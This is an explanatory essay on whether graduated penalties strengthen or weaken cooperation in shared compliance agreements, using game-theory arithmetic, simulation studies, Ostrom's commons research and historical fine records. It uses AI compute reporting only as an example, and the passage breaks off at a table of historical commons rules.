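# Whether graduated penalties build or erode cooperation in shared compliance agreements

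## What is a graduated penalty, and how could it help or harm an agreement?

A graduated penalty starts mild and rises with the number or gravity of a member's violations. A first offence might bring a warning or a token fine, a second a larger fine, and persistent offending the loss of membership. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) point out in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* that criminal law in most Western countries similarly adjusts punishment to the offence. Many legal systems also punish repeat offenders more severely than first-time ones. Groups with no court above them can adopt graduated penalties too. Fishing crews could attach them to a catch quota, and states to an emissions cap. AI companies could attach them to compute reporting, a duty to tell the other parties or an authority about AI training runs (the long computations that produce new models) or computing capacity above a set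 size.

Each of these is a shared compliance agreement, in which several parties commit to one another to follow a rule that each would gain by breaking while the others keep it. Some researchers expect penalties that start small to hold such an agreement together, while others see ways they could weaken it. They disagree largely about what members conclude from a small penalty.

### The dilemma in numbers

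Economists use the public goods game to study the temptation to break a shared rule. Each of four members has 20 units of money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. If all four contribute everything, the fund of 80 grows to 128 and each member receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the fund of 60 grows to 96 and each member receives 24. The three contributors end with 24, and the free rider ends with 44 because it also kept its original 20.

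A member who contributes 20 gets only 8 back, and so loses 12 whatever the others do. A member who cares only about its own earnings therefore contributes nothing, and four such members end with 20 each when they could have had 32. Playing a fixed number of rounds does not help them. Nobody contributes in the last round because there is no later round to affect, which removes the reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first.

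People in laboratories cooperate more than this, though not reliably. The political economist Elinor Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000) summarised the repeated findings. Subjects contribute 40 to 60 percent of their money in the first round, contributions then decline, and more than 70 percent of subjects give nothing in an announced last round. Those who expect others to contribute are more likely to do so themselves. Ostrom attributed this pattern to a mix of players. Rational egoists behave as the arithmetic predicts, conditional cooperators contribute as long as enough others do, and willing punishers will pay to penalise free riders. The least patient conditional cooperators cut their contributions when they see free riding, which discourages the next least patient, and cooperation declines although most members would have preferred to keep it. A penalty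 schedule has to prevent this decline as well as deter the egoists.

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is hard to fence off and gets used up as people take from it. It reverses the problem in the game, because members take from a shared stock instead of giving to one. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole profit but bears only a quarter of the damage in a group of four, or a hundredth in a group of a hundred. Violations can also leave a lasting loss, because fish caught this year do not breed next year, whereas the experimenter can hand out a fresh 20 every round. A catch quota regulates taking, while compute reporting looks more like giving, since each firm bears the burden of disclosure and all the parties benefit from knowing what the others are building.

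### Kinds of penalty

Suppose a member of the four-person group withholds its contribution in three separate rounds. A flat penalty is the same for every violation, such as 8 each time. A strict penalty is severe from the first violation on, perhaps 40 each time. A graduated penalty rises with repeated violations, for example from 2 to 10 to 40. "Flat" and "strict" describe different features, so a constant fine of 40 is both. If a graduated schedule does better or worse than a strict one in an experiment, the cause may be the increases or just the gentler start.

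Graduated penalties need not be fines. Many agreements penalise a violator by withdrawing good standing, the benefits a member keeps only while its record is clean, such as access, reputation or lighter inspection. Penalties can also vary without being graduated. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), a study of historical commons in England, Spain and the Netherlands, distinguishes graduated sanctions from "differentiated" ones, which vary for the same breach with its circumstances or the offender's status. A fine that doubles at night is differentiated, and it is graduated only if it also rises with repeated offences.

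Game theorists long supposed that self-governing groups needed something harsher than any of these, a grim trigger: a strategy that ends cooperation for good after a single violation. In the four-member game, one withheld contribution would lead everybody to stop contributing, and each member would earn 20 a round in place of 32 from then on. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, set out the condition under which that threat works:

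δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T is the payoff from breaking the rule while others keep it, R the payoff when all keep it, and P the payoff when nobody does. The discount factor δ is the weight a member gives to next round's earnings relative to this round's. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 44, R = 32 and P = 20, that fraction is 12/24, so it is enough that members value the next round at least half as much as this one.

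That condition is easy to meet. Grim trigger's weakness is that the penalty falls on compliant members as well as the violator, and a single false alarm is enough to set it off. Li and colleagues give the example of users who mistake a natural dip in a resource's yield for cheating, after which cooperation never returns. De Moor and colleagues liken the strategy to mutually assured destruction. In their reading of Ostrom, the initial forgiveness of graduated sanctions matters more than the punishment.

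### What a schedule can grade by

The word "graduated" covers schedules that respond to quite different facts, and researchers have tested different ones under the same name.

A graduated penalty can increase with the number of times a member has broken the rule before. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment that used this form.

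A graduated penalty can also depend on the gravity of a single violation. Shimao and Nakamaru simulated a population that plays a four-member public goods game and punishes low contributors. Each simulated punisher has a threshold for acceptable contributions and a "strictness" setting. When strictness is low, the punishment shrinks gradually as the other player's contribution grows. When it is very high, the punishment is near its maximum for any contribution below the threshold and almost vanishes above it, a policy they call zero tolerance. Players' past offences don't affect the punishment. "Strict" here means that punishment drops sharply at the threshold, which is not quite the same as a severe penalty for a first offence.

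The remaining possibility is to grade by the share of members who violate. Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, built a model of this kind with climate agreements in mind. Their groups must reach a minimum number of contributors or risk losing everything they have left, and the fine on each violator is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−η[j − (N − n)]))

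where j is the number of violators, N the size of the group, n the number of contributors it needs, and η the steepness of the rise. In a group of four that needs three contributors, the fine stands at half its ceiling when one member violates and climbs as others join in. The fine tracks the harm to the group. It follows that a member with a spotless record can pay heavily because many others broke the rule at the same moment, while a habitual violator who always acts alone gets off with the lower amount every time.

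Under compute reporting, penalties that rise with repetition, gravity, or the share of members in violation would treat the same violations differently. In one case, a firm files its reports a week late for the third time. In another, a firm with a clean record conceals the largest training run of the year. In a third, half the firms file nothing. A schedule that counts repetitions would punish the late filer most severely, while one that weighs gravity would do so for the concealment. Only a schedule based on the share of violators would treat the mass failure as the most serious. Counting repetitions requires a record that members accept and a way to attribute each violation to a particular member. Weighing gravity requires an agreed scale of harm. Grading by share requires a reliable count of who has complied at a given time.

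### Two hypotheses about the mild first step

A small first penalty usually leaves the violation profitable. In the worked game, a free rider fined 2 still ends up 10 better off than if it had contributed. Ostrom noted the same in long-surviving commons, where initial sanctions are often too low to change the expected balance of costs and benefits. Any good or harm the first penalty does therefore comes mostly from what members learn from it, and the two hypotheses disagree about what that is.

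Ostrom described how graduated penalties could build cooperation, with the first penalty serving mainly to inform. Anyone can break a rule by misreading it or running into difficulties. The offender learns from a small penalty that others noticed, which also makes it more credible that they would notice anyone else's breach. Because the penalty is only a token, the offender also learns that the others still trust them and want the lapse acknowledged, so there is no cause to resent the penalty or leave. Conditional cooperators see that somebody is checking and can go on contributing without fearing that they are the only ones. Members who break the rule repeatedly face increasing penalties and may finally have to leave. Ostrom counted graduated sanctions among the design principles she found in long-lasting commons.

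The rival hypothesis is that a mild first penalty invites violations and weakens the motives that kept members honest. A member who gains 12 from a violation and is fined 2 may treat the fine as a fee for a permitted act. If the fines rise from 2 to 10 to 40 and each violation gains 12, a calculating member would break the rule twice, keep 12 after fines and then stop, provided the others went on contributing. Penalties, whether mild or severe, may also weaken members' trust in each other. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) argue in *Undermining trust and cooperation* that a sanctioning system can give people the idea that others act in their own interest, and so weaken the belief that others cooperate from inner motivation. Members who would have complied anyway may then comply only as far as the penalty obliges them to. When a penalty weakens a willingness to comply that existed without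 it, the effect is called crowding out.

Ostrom recognised a version of this danger. She suggested that the worst arrangement may be one in which outside authorities impose rules but monitor them weakly, because members then have less reason to form their own norms and cheats are unlikely to be caught. Her favourable account of mild penalties concerns groups that make and police their own rules, so the two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Neither establishes what happens in the intermediate case, where members negotiate the rules and an outside body enforces them.

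Both hypotheses could also be right about different people. A conditional cooperator who slips may see a token fine as a reminder, while a rational egoist may see it as a bargain. Which reaction dominates would then depend on the mix of members and on whether they believe heavier penalties will follow. A group in which mild penalties lead offenders to reoffend and compliant members to comply less would be the strongest evidence against the first hypothesis. The strongest evidence against the second would be a group whose members keep complying after the penalties have gone.

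### Compliance, trust and efficiency

A study of "cooperation" may measure any of several things, and a penalty schedule can improve one while damaging another. The simplest is compliance, which is whether members follow the rule or how much they contribute. Trust is a member's belief that the others will comply even when they could gain by not complying. Efficiency is the group's total earnings, minus the costs of punishing, compared with the most it could have earned.

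High compliance is weak evidence of trust. As Ostrom pointed out, strong outside monitoring and penalties can enforce cooperation without members developing any norms. Four members who contribute because they trust one another look the same from the outside as four who contribute to avoid a fine of 40. Researchers can tell the groups apart by asking members what they expect of the others, or by removing the penalty and watching what happens. Studies can also treat trust as a condition that exists before the penalty. Balliet and Van Lange, in a quantitative review of 83 studies across 18 societies, compared how much punishment raises cooperation in high-trust and low-trust societies. Such a study addresses where penalties work, not whether they leave members more trusting afterwards.

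Efficiency can fall while compliance holds steady, because penalties destroy earnings. Under peer punishment, members pay a cost to reduce the earnings of other members. Suppose each of the three contributors in the worked game spends 2 to take 6 from the free rider. The free rider drops from 44 to 26 and each contributor from 24 to 22, so the group's total falls from 116 to 92, out of a possible 128. Efficiency falls from about 91 percent to 72 percent, though nobody's contribution changed. The punishment is worth its cost only if it gets the free rider contributing again for long enough. Central punishment, in which an authority or an automatic rule applies the penalty on the group's behalf, also has running costs. Someone must assign the sanction, pursue the offender and sometimes go to court, and De Moor and colleagues argue that most of the literature on commons underestimates this expense.

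Couto and colleagues computed the share of groups that reached their target separately from the average payoff. This separation is just as useful for judging severe penalties. If nobody ever incurs a fine of 40, the group pays only for monitoring, and the fine can produce full compliance and high efficiency in the same round. Neither figure shows whether members trust one another more or less as a result.

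## How large must each step be to deter a violation?

A severe fine that nobody ever has to pay costs a group little, but it works only if members expect to lose by violating. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual way of calculating this in 1968. A self-interested member compares the gain from one violation, b, with the penalty F multiplied by the probability p that somebody detects the violation. The penalty deters if

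p × F ≥ b, or equivalently F ≥ b / p

Suppose a violation brings in 10 and the group detects half of all violations. A fine of 10 would be enough if the group detected every violation, but at this rate it costs the violator only 5 on average, so a flat penalty has to be at least 20. The same arithmetic applies to the fines in current AI law, where the gain b is whatever a firm gets by not reporting a training run.

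The calculation assumes that a member violates deliberately, cares only about average earnings, gains the same amount and runs the same risk of detection each time, and stands to lose nothing except the fine. Most arguments for graduated penalties drop one of these assumptions.

### A ladder of 4, 20 and 60

If a graduated penalty replaces the flat fine, a member pays 4 for the first violation the group detects, 20 for the second and 60 for each one after that.

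| Earlier detections | Fine | Average fine per violation | Average profit per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| One | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Two or more | 60 | 30 | −20 |

A member with a clean record gains 8 on average from each violation, so it keeps violating until the group catches it. Half of these members are caught on their first violation, a quarter on their second and an eighth on their third, and the average number of violations is two. Two violations bring in 20, so the net gain after a fine of 4 is 16. In general, a member that violates until it is caught and then complies earns b/p − F₁ on average, where F₁ is the first fine.

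At a fine of 20, the member is indifferent between violating and complying. If it violates anyway, it will commit two more violations on average, and the others will bear the harm of four violations instead of two. A second fine of 21 would make complying the better choice. At a fine of 60, the member loses 20 per violation on average and complies.

Under a flat fine of 4, a member who violated in each of 20 rounds would earn 160 and never have a reason to stop. The ladder limits the gain to 16 and, once the tie is gone, the number of violations to about two. These limits hold only as long as the group keeps its records. If it erases them every year, each member can start a new run of lightly fined violations every year. Some runs are also longer than average, since one violator in eight escapes detection three times and goes on to a fourth violation. A group can probably tolerate that when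 the violation is a late report, but it may not be able to when a single violation does lasting harm.

The ladder cannot deter this member's first violation. If the group raised the top fine from 60 to 6,000, the member would follow the same plan and still come out 16 ahead, because it can start complying after its first detection and never pay the higher fines. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, proved the equivalent result for people who can offend in two periods. An offender who stops after one detection never pays the second fine, so only a first fine of at least b/p removes the profit from that plan.

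However, when a law limits what first-time offenders can pay, Müller and Schmitz (2015), in *Overdeterrence of repeat offenders when penalties for first-time offenders are restricted*, find that the prospect of a large later fine also helps to deter the first offence. The ladder might have this effect if gains vary. Suppose a member could gain 5 by violating now and 10 by violating next round, after which the agreement ends. Under a flat fine of 4, it would do both. Under the ladder, violating now earns 3 after the average fine, but there is an even chance of detection, which would remove the 8 it expects to make next round. The expected loss of 4 exceeds the 3, so the member complies now and saves its one lightly fined violation for next round. Later steps can therefore postpone a first violation or prevent the less profitable ones, but they do not remove the incentive to violate at least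 once when the gain is high.

### What a clean record must be worth

The first fine can stay at 4 if the member loses something else at the same time. Suppose the group also withdraws good standing from any member it catches, and call the value of that loss G. The condition becomes

0.5 × (4 + G) ≥ 10

so G must be at least 16. This is the same 16 that the member would otherwise have made from its run of cheap violations. For any first fine, good standing must be worth at least b/p − F₁.

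A penalty's deterrent effect depends on the total value of the loss to the violator over the time it lasts. If a suspended member loses 2 a round and doesn't discount future rounds, the suspension has to last eight rounds for the loss to reach 16. A permanent loss of 1.6 a round is also worth 16 to a member with a discount factor of 0.9, because 1.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 16. A member that plans to leave the agreement soon, or makes little use of the shared benefits, loses less, and the same suspension may not deter it. The required loss rises quickly as detection gets worse. If the group detects a quarter of violations, the total loss has to reach 40 and good standing must be worth 36. If it detects one in ten, good standing must be worth 96.

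The group also has to withdraw standing at the first detection. If it waits until the third, the first violation brings only a fine of 4, and a calculating member again comes out 16 ahead. Withdrawing standing this early makes it hard to keep the first step mild, because a member who misread the rule would lose the same 20 as one who cheated on purpose. The group can let members earn their standing back, but a shorter suspension deters only if the benefits withheld are worth more per round.

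Ostrom's favourable account of token fines avoids this difficulty as long as most members are conditional cooperators, who wouldn't take the available 16. The requirement matters only for rational egoists, so a group that knew it had none could do without it.

### Why charge repeat offenders more at all?

A first fine large enough to deter everybody would also prevent second offences, which makes it hard to explain why so many legal systems charge repeat offenders more. Emons's note makes the practice even harder to explain. In his model a person can commit the same offence in each of two periods and must pay all fines out of a fixed wealth, W, so the government cannot charge for a first offence whatever it reserves for a second. Because detection costs money, the government wants to deter both offences with the lowest possible probability of detection. It does this by taking the offender's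 entire wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second, with detection at p = b / (W − b).

Suppose a member has 40 to lose and gains 10 from each violation. Two equal fines of 20 deter it only if the group detects at least half of all violations. A fine of 40 followed by nothing requires detecting only a third. At that rate, the member's most tempting plan is to violate once and, if caught, violate again for free. This brings in an average of 13.3 (10 plus a one-in-three chance of another 10), which equals the average fine. Fines of 4 and then 36 would not deter at any detection rate, because even a certain fine of 4 is less than the gain. Moving money to the first fine deters more because the member can owe the second only after paying the first.

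The second fine can be zero because the first deters everyone, so nobody reaches a second offence. This also makes the result fragile, and Emons acknowledged that anyone the first fine fails to deter would always offend again, since the second offence costs nothing. His result also relies on a single stock of wealth that has to cover both fines. Where offenders can pay up to some maximum in every period, he noted, the best schedule is typically that maximum both times. This flat fine would be the closer comparison for companies or states with continuing income. Neither version of the model yields a rising fine, and Emons suggested that the explanation for rising fines might have to come from ideas of fairness and justice.

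Other economists have based the case for escalating penalties on what enforcers do not know. In *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, Polinsky and Rubinfeld assume that people gain different amounts from an offence and that the government cannot observe those gains, so a second offence is evidence of a high gain. In the ladder's terms, if some members gain 10 from a violation and others 30, a fine of 20 deters only those who gain 10. A member that still violates probably gains 30, and deterring it takes a fine of 60. The result depends on the assumptions. Of the four cases in the paper, heavier fines for repeat offenders may be optimal in one and lighter fines in another, and in two the fine should not change. In *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, Miceli (2013) also started from the enforcer's uncertainty about gains and derived conditions under which rising penalties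 both minimise costs and remain worth imposing when the time comes.

The chance of detection may also change with experience. *Repeat Offenders* (Mungan, 2010) considers offenders who learn to evade detection. If a practised violator in the example escapes five times out of six, the fine needed to deter it rises from 20 to 60. Detection could just as well become easier. Emons's survey of the literature includes Dana's argument that authorities detect known offenders more easily, which would call for declining penalties. If the group watched a former violator closely enough to detect four violations in five, a fine of 12.5 would deter it.

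Accidents are the best reason to start with low fines. In a later paper, Emons allowed for law-abiding people committing the offence by accident. Fines should then fall with each offence if the gain from it is small, and rise if the gain is large. He found that rising fines work by making honesty more attractive rather than by making crime less attractive. Accidents also undo the assumption that a member can avoid the higher fines simply by deciding to comply. Suppose a member slips by accident in one round out of ten, and the group detects half of these slips. Its accidents cost it an average of 0.2 a round at a fine of 4, and 1 a round at a fine of 20. A clean record is therefore worth something even to a member that never intends to violate again. Wrongful penalties are another reason to start low, because the same innocent party is unlikely to suffer two in a row. For that reason Chu,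 Hu and Huang, whose model Emons also describes, favoured charging first offenders slightly less and repeat offenders slightly more.

Hidden gains and learned evasion can justify raising the fine from 20 to 60, but not starting at 4, which is far below what it would take to deter even the least tempted member. Starting that low makes sense only if the group believes that many first violations are accidents, faces a legal limit on first fines, or accepts Ostrom's view that most first violators do not weigh the gain against the fine.

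### Models of graduated punishment

The deterrence condition describes one member and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Several researchers have instead modelled whole groups whose members copy successful behaviour or learn from experience. Their results follow from assumptions about simulated members, not from observations of any fishery, company or treaty.

Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, asked which fines maximise a group's total payoff. According to Couto and colleagues, fines that grow with the size of the offence can do so in a static model where punishing costs nothing. Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, summarise the conditions under which graduated penalties work best, which are that false reports are rare and that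 members differ in how strongly they respond to differences in payoff. Differences in responsiveness might matter because a member who barely responds to fines will go on taking slightly too much whatever the charge, so a severe fine for a small excess destroys that member's earnings without changing its behaviour. Charging little for small excesses wastes less of such members' earnings and still allows a heavy fine to deter others from large ones.

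Zosh and colleagues tested fines of this type on simulated members who learn by trial and error. Four members each take between 0 and 5 units from a shared resource. The group does best if everyone takes 2, but selfish members end up taking 5. Monitoring is perfect, and a simulated planner searches for the schedule of fines, none above 10, that leaves the group best off. For members who understand the game and make only rare random mistakes, the best fines are about 0.75 for taking 3 units, 1.49 for 4 and 2.22 for 5. Applied to the learning members, that schedule recovered about 15 percent of the welfare lost to selfish behaviour. The planner's search arrived at fines of 0.99, 1.70 and 10, which recovered about 91 percent. Members who are still experimenting need larger fines than the deterrence condition implies, because they have to find out that a violation leaves them worse off.

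The planner's schedule is nearly graduated, with a small fine for a small excess and the maximum for the worst. It took this form because members had to assume that similar actions have similar consequences, and because the fines were lost to the group. When the planner could return the fines to members, it chose 0.8, 10 and 9.99, which is close to the maximum for all but the smallest excess. Gentle fines were therefore useful mainly because fines destroyed earnings. Even the mild first fine of 0.99 was above the 0.75 needed to deter a calculating member, whereas the ladder's first fine of 4 is well below the 20 needed there.

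Who meets whom also makes a difference. In the simulations by Shimao and Nakamaru, a punisher facing a player who contributes x pays a cost of

f × exp(−(x/u)^a)

where f is the punisher's severity, u its threshold and a its strictness. The punished player loses β times that amount. With a = 2, somebody who contributes half the threshold still receives 78 percent of the maximum punishment, and somebody who contributes one and a half times the threshold receives about 11 percent. Their zero-tolerance policy corresponds to a = 1,000. Shimao and Nakamaru placed 2,500 players on a square grid and had them play either always with their neighbours or with partners drawn at random. Players with low scores tended to give up their strategy and copy somebody else's. Contributions to the common fund were multiplied by 3, punishment cost its target ten times what it cost the punisher, and everybody began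 by contributing and punishing nothing.

A short early report in Japanese, Shimao and Nakamaru (2010), in *公共財ゲームにおける罰の厳格性と空間構造からの影響*, gives the average contribution after a million generations, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Partners | Graduated (a = 2) | Strict (a = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Drawn at random | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Without punishment, contributions stayed below 0.07 in both settings. Among neighbours, a strict punisher meets the same few players repeatedly, and they must raise their contributions above its threshold to escape the full penalty. Among strangers, a strict punisher gives up payoff to impose the full penalty on somebody it may never meet again, and others will benefit if that player improves. Graduated punishment reduces the punisher's loss. Shimao and Nakamaru speculated that strict punishment would evolve in small, fixed societies and graduated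 punishment in fluid ones.

Under their copying rule, however, lowering a rival's score makes the rival more likely to give up its strategy, so punishing brings an advantage whether or not it improves behaviour. An earlier model by Nakamaru and Dieckmann, with a different rule, produced neither cooperation nor punishment among randomly matched players. The advantage of graduated punishment among strangers may therefore be due more to this copying rule than to how strangers interact in general. Members of a real agreement do not usually replace one another in this way.

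Couto and colleagues simulated fines that rise with the number of violators in a group. They found that graduated penalties have an advantage, partly because of the cost of enforcement. In the simulations, 100 players meet in groups of four. Each group needs three contributors, who each give up a tenth of what they own. Some contributors also pay a tax to support an institution that fines violators. This creates a second free-rider problem, because every contributor would prefer somebody else to pay for enforcement.

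They compared a fixed fine and fixed tax with two alternatives, one in which only the fine rose with the number of violators and one in which the tax rose as well. The average fine was the same in each case, so the graduated versions weren't harsher overall. Rising fines alone produced more contributors but little more support for the institution. When the tax also varied with the number of violators, supporting the institution cost almost nothing in groups where everybody complied, and players kept doing it. When groups that fell short ran only a low risk of losing everything, this version delivered the public good more than three times as often as the fixed one. Several small institutions also did better than a single institution covering the whole population. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*,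 likewise find that enforcers pay less when punishment adapts to circumstances than when the fine is fixed.

None of these models includes a repeat offender, but *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, by Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, simulates penalties that rise with repetition. Ninety players, a third of them selfish, fight through up to 60 levels of a survival game and share the weapons and potions they win. A player who breaks the agreed rules of battle can lose access to this shared stock for some number of levels. Exclusion also hurts the group, since an unarmed player is little help in the next fight. The paper compares exclusions of fixed length, exclusions that a leader can adjust to the offender's health, and graduated exclusions that last one level longer for each repeated offence, up to a maximum, with 30 runs of each setting.

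With fixed exclusions, the group got furthest when each exclusion lasted about four levels. Shorter ones let free riders waste equipment, and exclusions of seven or more levels left too many players unarmed. With graduated exclusions, performance rose until the maximum reached about five levels, then stayed about the same at higher maximums because hardly any player offended often enough to reach them. A player facing a five-level exclusion has already served exclusions of one, two, three and four levels, ten in all, with chances to rearm in between.

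Blackledge and colleagues concluded that graduated exclusion is the best strategy, which is a stronger claim than their results support. At the best length, all three methods did about equally well. With a maximum of two levels or fewer, graduated exclusion was practically the same as a short fixed exclusion and did equally poorly, while the adjustable version did better. The advantage of graduated exclusion was that the group could set the maximum too high without doing worse. This helps a group that doesn't know the right penalty and can't run its agreement 30 times to find it, but it has less to do with deterrence. Blackledge and colleagues explain the plateau chiefly by who holds weapons when the fighting starts, and mention only as a possibility that players had a stronger incentive to take part.

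## Do long-lasting commons use graduated penalties?

Villages were raising fines for repeat offenders centuries before anyone modelled the practice. Ostrom (1990) made it well known. *Governing the Commons* examined mountain villages and irrigation systems that had managed a shared resource for generations. Their rules varied too much to explain why they had all lasted, so she looked for features the rules shared and identified eight "design principles". The fifth holds that members who break a rule are likely to face graduated sanctions, "depending on the seriousness and context of the offense", from other members or from officials accountable to the members.

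This wording covers more than fines that rise with each offense. It lets a penalty vary with the seriousness and circumstances of the offense and doesn't mention repetition, although the explanation that follows is largely about repeat offenders. Ostrom called the whole list "quite speculative" and was not yet willing to argue that a lasting institution needs every item on it.

### Fines in four countries

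The clearest graduated schedules in the book come from Japan. Ostrom drew on Margaret McKean's research on three mountain villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which opened their common land only at set times. In most villages, pairs of hired "detectives" patrolled on horseback. A detective who caught an occasional intruder could settle the matter by demanding cash and sake for himself. The village kept the illegal harvest and charged a fine for the return of the intruder's tools and horse. Written codes set higher penalties for repeat offenders, and fines ranged from very low to extremely high depending on how serious the offence was and how willing the offender was to make amends. The last resorts were ostracism and banishment.

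A former detective in Hirano told McKean that he once found thirty intruders at the same time, some of them heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises before the official opening day because they thought the village headman had set the date too late to save their crops. They still had to pay, but with a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake. If Hirano had based its fines on the share of members breaking the rule, as in the simulations by Couto and colleagues, the size of the group would have raised the penalty. The villagers seem to have taken the number of violators as a sign that the headman might be wrong.

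The best figures come from Castellón, an irrigation district in eastern Spain whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. Guards and farmers brought 441 cases against offenders in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 42 percent of the fines were for taking water illegally, and the rest were for harm to others, such as flooding a road. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once that year. Officials could levy high fines, but according to the historian Thomas Glick, whose work Ostrom used, they charged a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay.

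Ostrom estimated how often farmers broke the rules. Roughly 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, and the books record around 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 percent. If the guards missed three of every four thefts, the true rate was still only 3.2 percent. Yet stealing water in a dry season could occasionally save an entire crop. If the guards caught only one theft in four, a fine would have to be four times the value of the stolen water to deter a self-interested farmer, and the actual fines of a few pennies were far below that.

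Two other cases fit the principle less well. In the Philippines, a federation of nine irrigation associations rebuilds its dam every time the river destroys it, which can be three or four times a year. In 1980 the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and missed just over two. Members paid their fines for absence in full in five of the nine associations, and only one association had serious trouble collecting. Association by-laws usually allow suspension, expulsion and the confiscation of land, but Ostrom describes no steps between these and the fines. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The fines for exceeding this quota were substantial, and the official who levied them kept half. Ostrom mentions no milder first penalty.

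All four countries therefore have examples of lasting agreements with penalties, but only the Japanese codes clearly raise penalties for repeated offences. Castellón's fines depended on gravity and circumstances. In both places, the penalty for a first offence was usually very small.

### Why a few pennies might be enough

To explain compliance when penalties are so low, Ostrom borrowed the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from Margaret Levi's work on taxation. Most taxpayers pay without being forced, but they know the state can coerce evaders it catches, and they keep paying only while they believe others do too. In Levi's theory, coercion mainly assures willing taxpayers that they are not being exploited.

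Members of a commons have a private reason to watch each other. A farmer on a Spanish canal waits near his headgate for the farmer ahead of him to finish, so he can easily see any cheating. If he sees none, he learns that he can safely follow the rules himself. If he catches a neighbour who normally complies but is about to lose a crop, the group has little reason to impose a large fine. The farmer might want the same leniency one day, and a heavy fine can make the neighbour resentful enough to start breaking the rules regularly.

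Repeat offenders are a greater threat, because other members may conclude that complying is foolish. The first penalty may only inform and reassure, but Ostrom expected monitors to raise it for repeat offenders. She added in a later article, *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), that the penalty must eventually make rule-breaking unattractive.

The records from Castellón are consistent with this explanation, but calculating farmers could also have complied to protect their reputations, whether or not the small fines reassured anybody. A farmer caught stealing water suffered some humiliation as well as the fine, in a community where he expected to spend his life and leave his land to his children. In the deterrence condition, his good standing could have been worth many times the fine. Ostrom acknowledged that reputation was important in all her cases, but argued that it couldn't have been sufficient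 by itself because every group also spent resources on monitoring and punishment. That is a good reason to think enforcement mattered, but it leaves open whether the penalties had to be graduated.

She also qualified her argument, saying that penalties ranging from trivial fines to banishment may work better than a large first fine where the people imposing them know a great deal about the offender's circumstances and the harm that excessive punishment could do. A guard without this knowledge can't tell whether a farmer broke a rule out of desperation or greed, and so has no good basis for leniency.

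### Success and failure in 36 cases

Ostrom openly chose cases that had endured where others failed. Such cases can show that lasting commons share a feature, but failed commons might have had it too. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, looked at both outcomes. They collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book that directly or indirectly supported or challenged her principles, and coded 77 cases from the more detailed ones.

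They coded a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. A principle counted as present if the account described conditions that satisfied it, and as absent if there was positive evidence against it. If an account was silent or ambiguous, they left the entry blank. Only 36 cases had entries for both the outcome and graduated penalties:

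| Outcome | Graduated penalties present | Graduated penalties absent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 13 | 4 |
| Failure | 7 | 12 |

Groups with graduated penalties succeeded in 13 of 20 cases (65 percent), and groups without them succeeded in 4 of 16 (25 percent). Cox and colleagues counted 25 cases as supporting the principle (successes with graduated penalties and failures without) and 11 as contradicting it. The correlation between graduated penalties and success was 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match.

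They gave a probability of 0.019 that chance alone would produce such a pattern, using a one-sided test, which counts only departures from chance that favour the principle. A two-sided test, which counts departures in either direction, gives about 0.023 for the same table. If one successful case with graduated penalties belonged in the other column, the two-sided figure would be 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A second person did not check the coding of every case, so an error of that size is quite possible.

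Researchers who admired Ostrom's list might also have been inclined to find its items in thriving commons. Of the 91 studies, 60 discussed the principles explicitly and 31 did not. However, the 31 showed no less support for the principles as a whole, averaging 3.97 on a five-point scale against 3.60 for the other 60, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A larger difficulty is that "absent" could mean a flat fine, a strict one or no penalty at all. The table puts all of these in one column, so it can't show whether a mild first penalty works better than a severe one. If most of the 16 groups in that column had no working penalties, the table would mainly compare punishing with not punishing.

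Graduated penalties also did worse than most of the other principles. Cox and colleagues split Ostrom's eight principles into eleven parts, and graduated penalties ranked eighth by the ratio of supporting to contradicting cases. The highest ratio, 11.7 to 1, was for monitors who are members of the group or accountable to it. Only one of nine failed cases had such monitors, while seven of 19 failed cases had graduated penalties. The ranking is rough because each part had its own subset of cases, but it suggests that graduated penalties are a less reliable sign of success than monitors who belong to the group or answer to it.

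### Written rules over several centuries

De Moor and colleagues tested the principle on a much longer record. They selected 24 historical commons, each of which had to have lasted at least 180 years and recorded rules in at least three different years. The researchers transcribed the surviving regulations, divided them into individual rules and coded whether each one carried a penalty and of what kind. These are the averages by country:

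| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of commons | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of rules with a penalty | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Share of graduated penalties | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Share of differentiated penalties | 1% | 27% | 0% |

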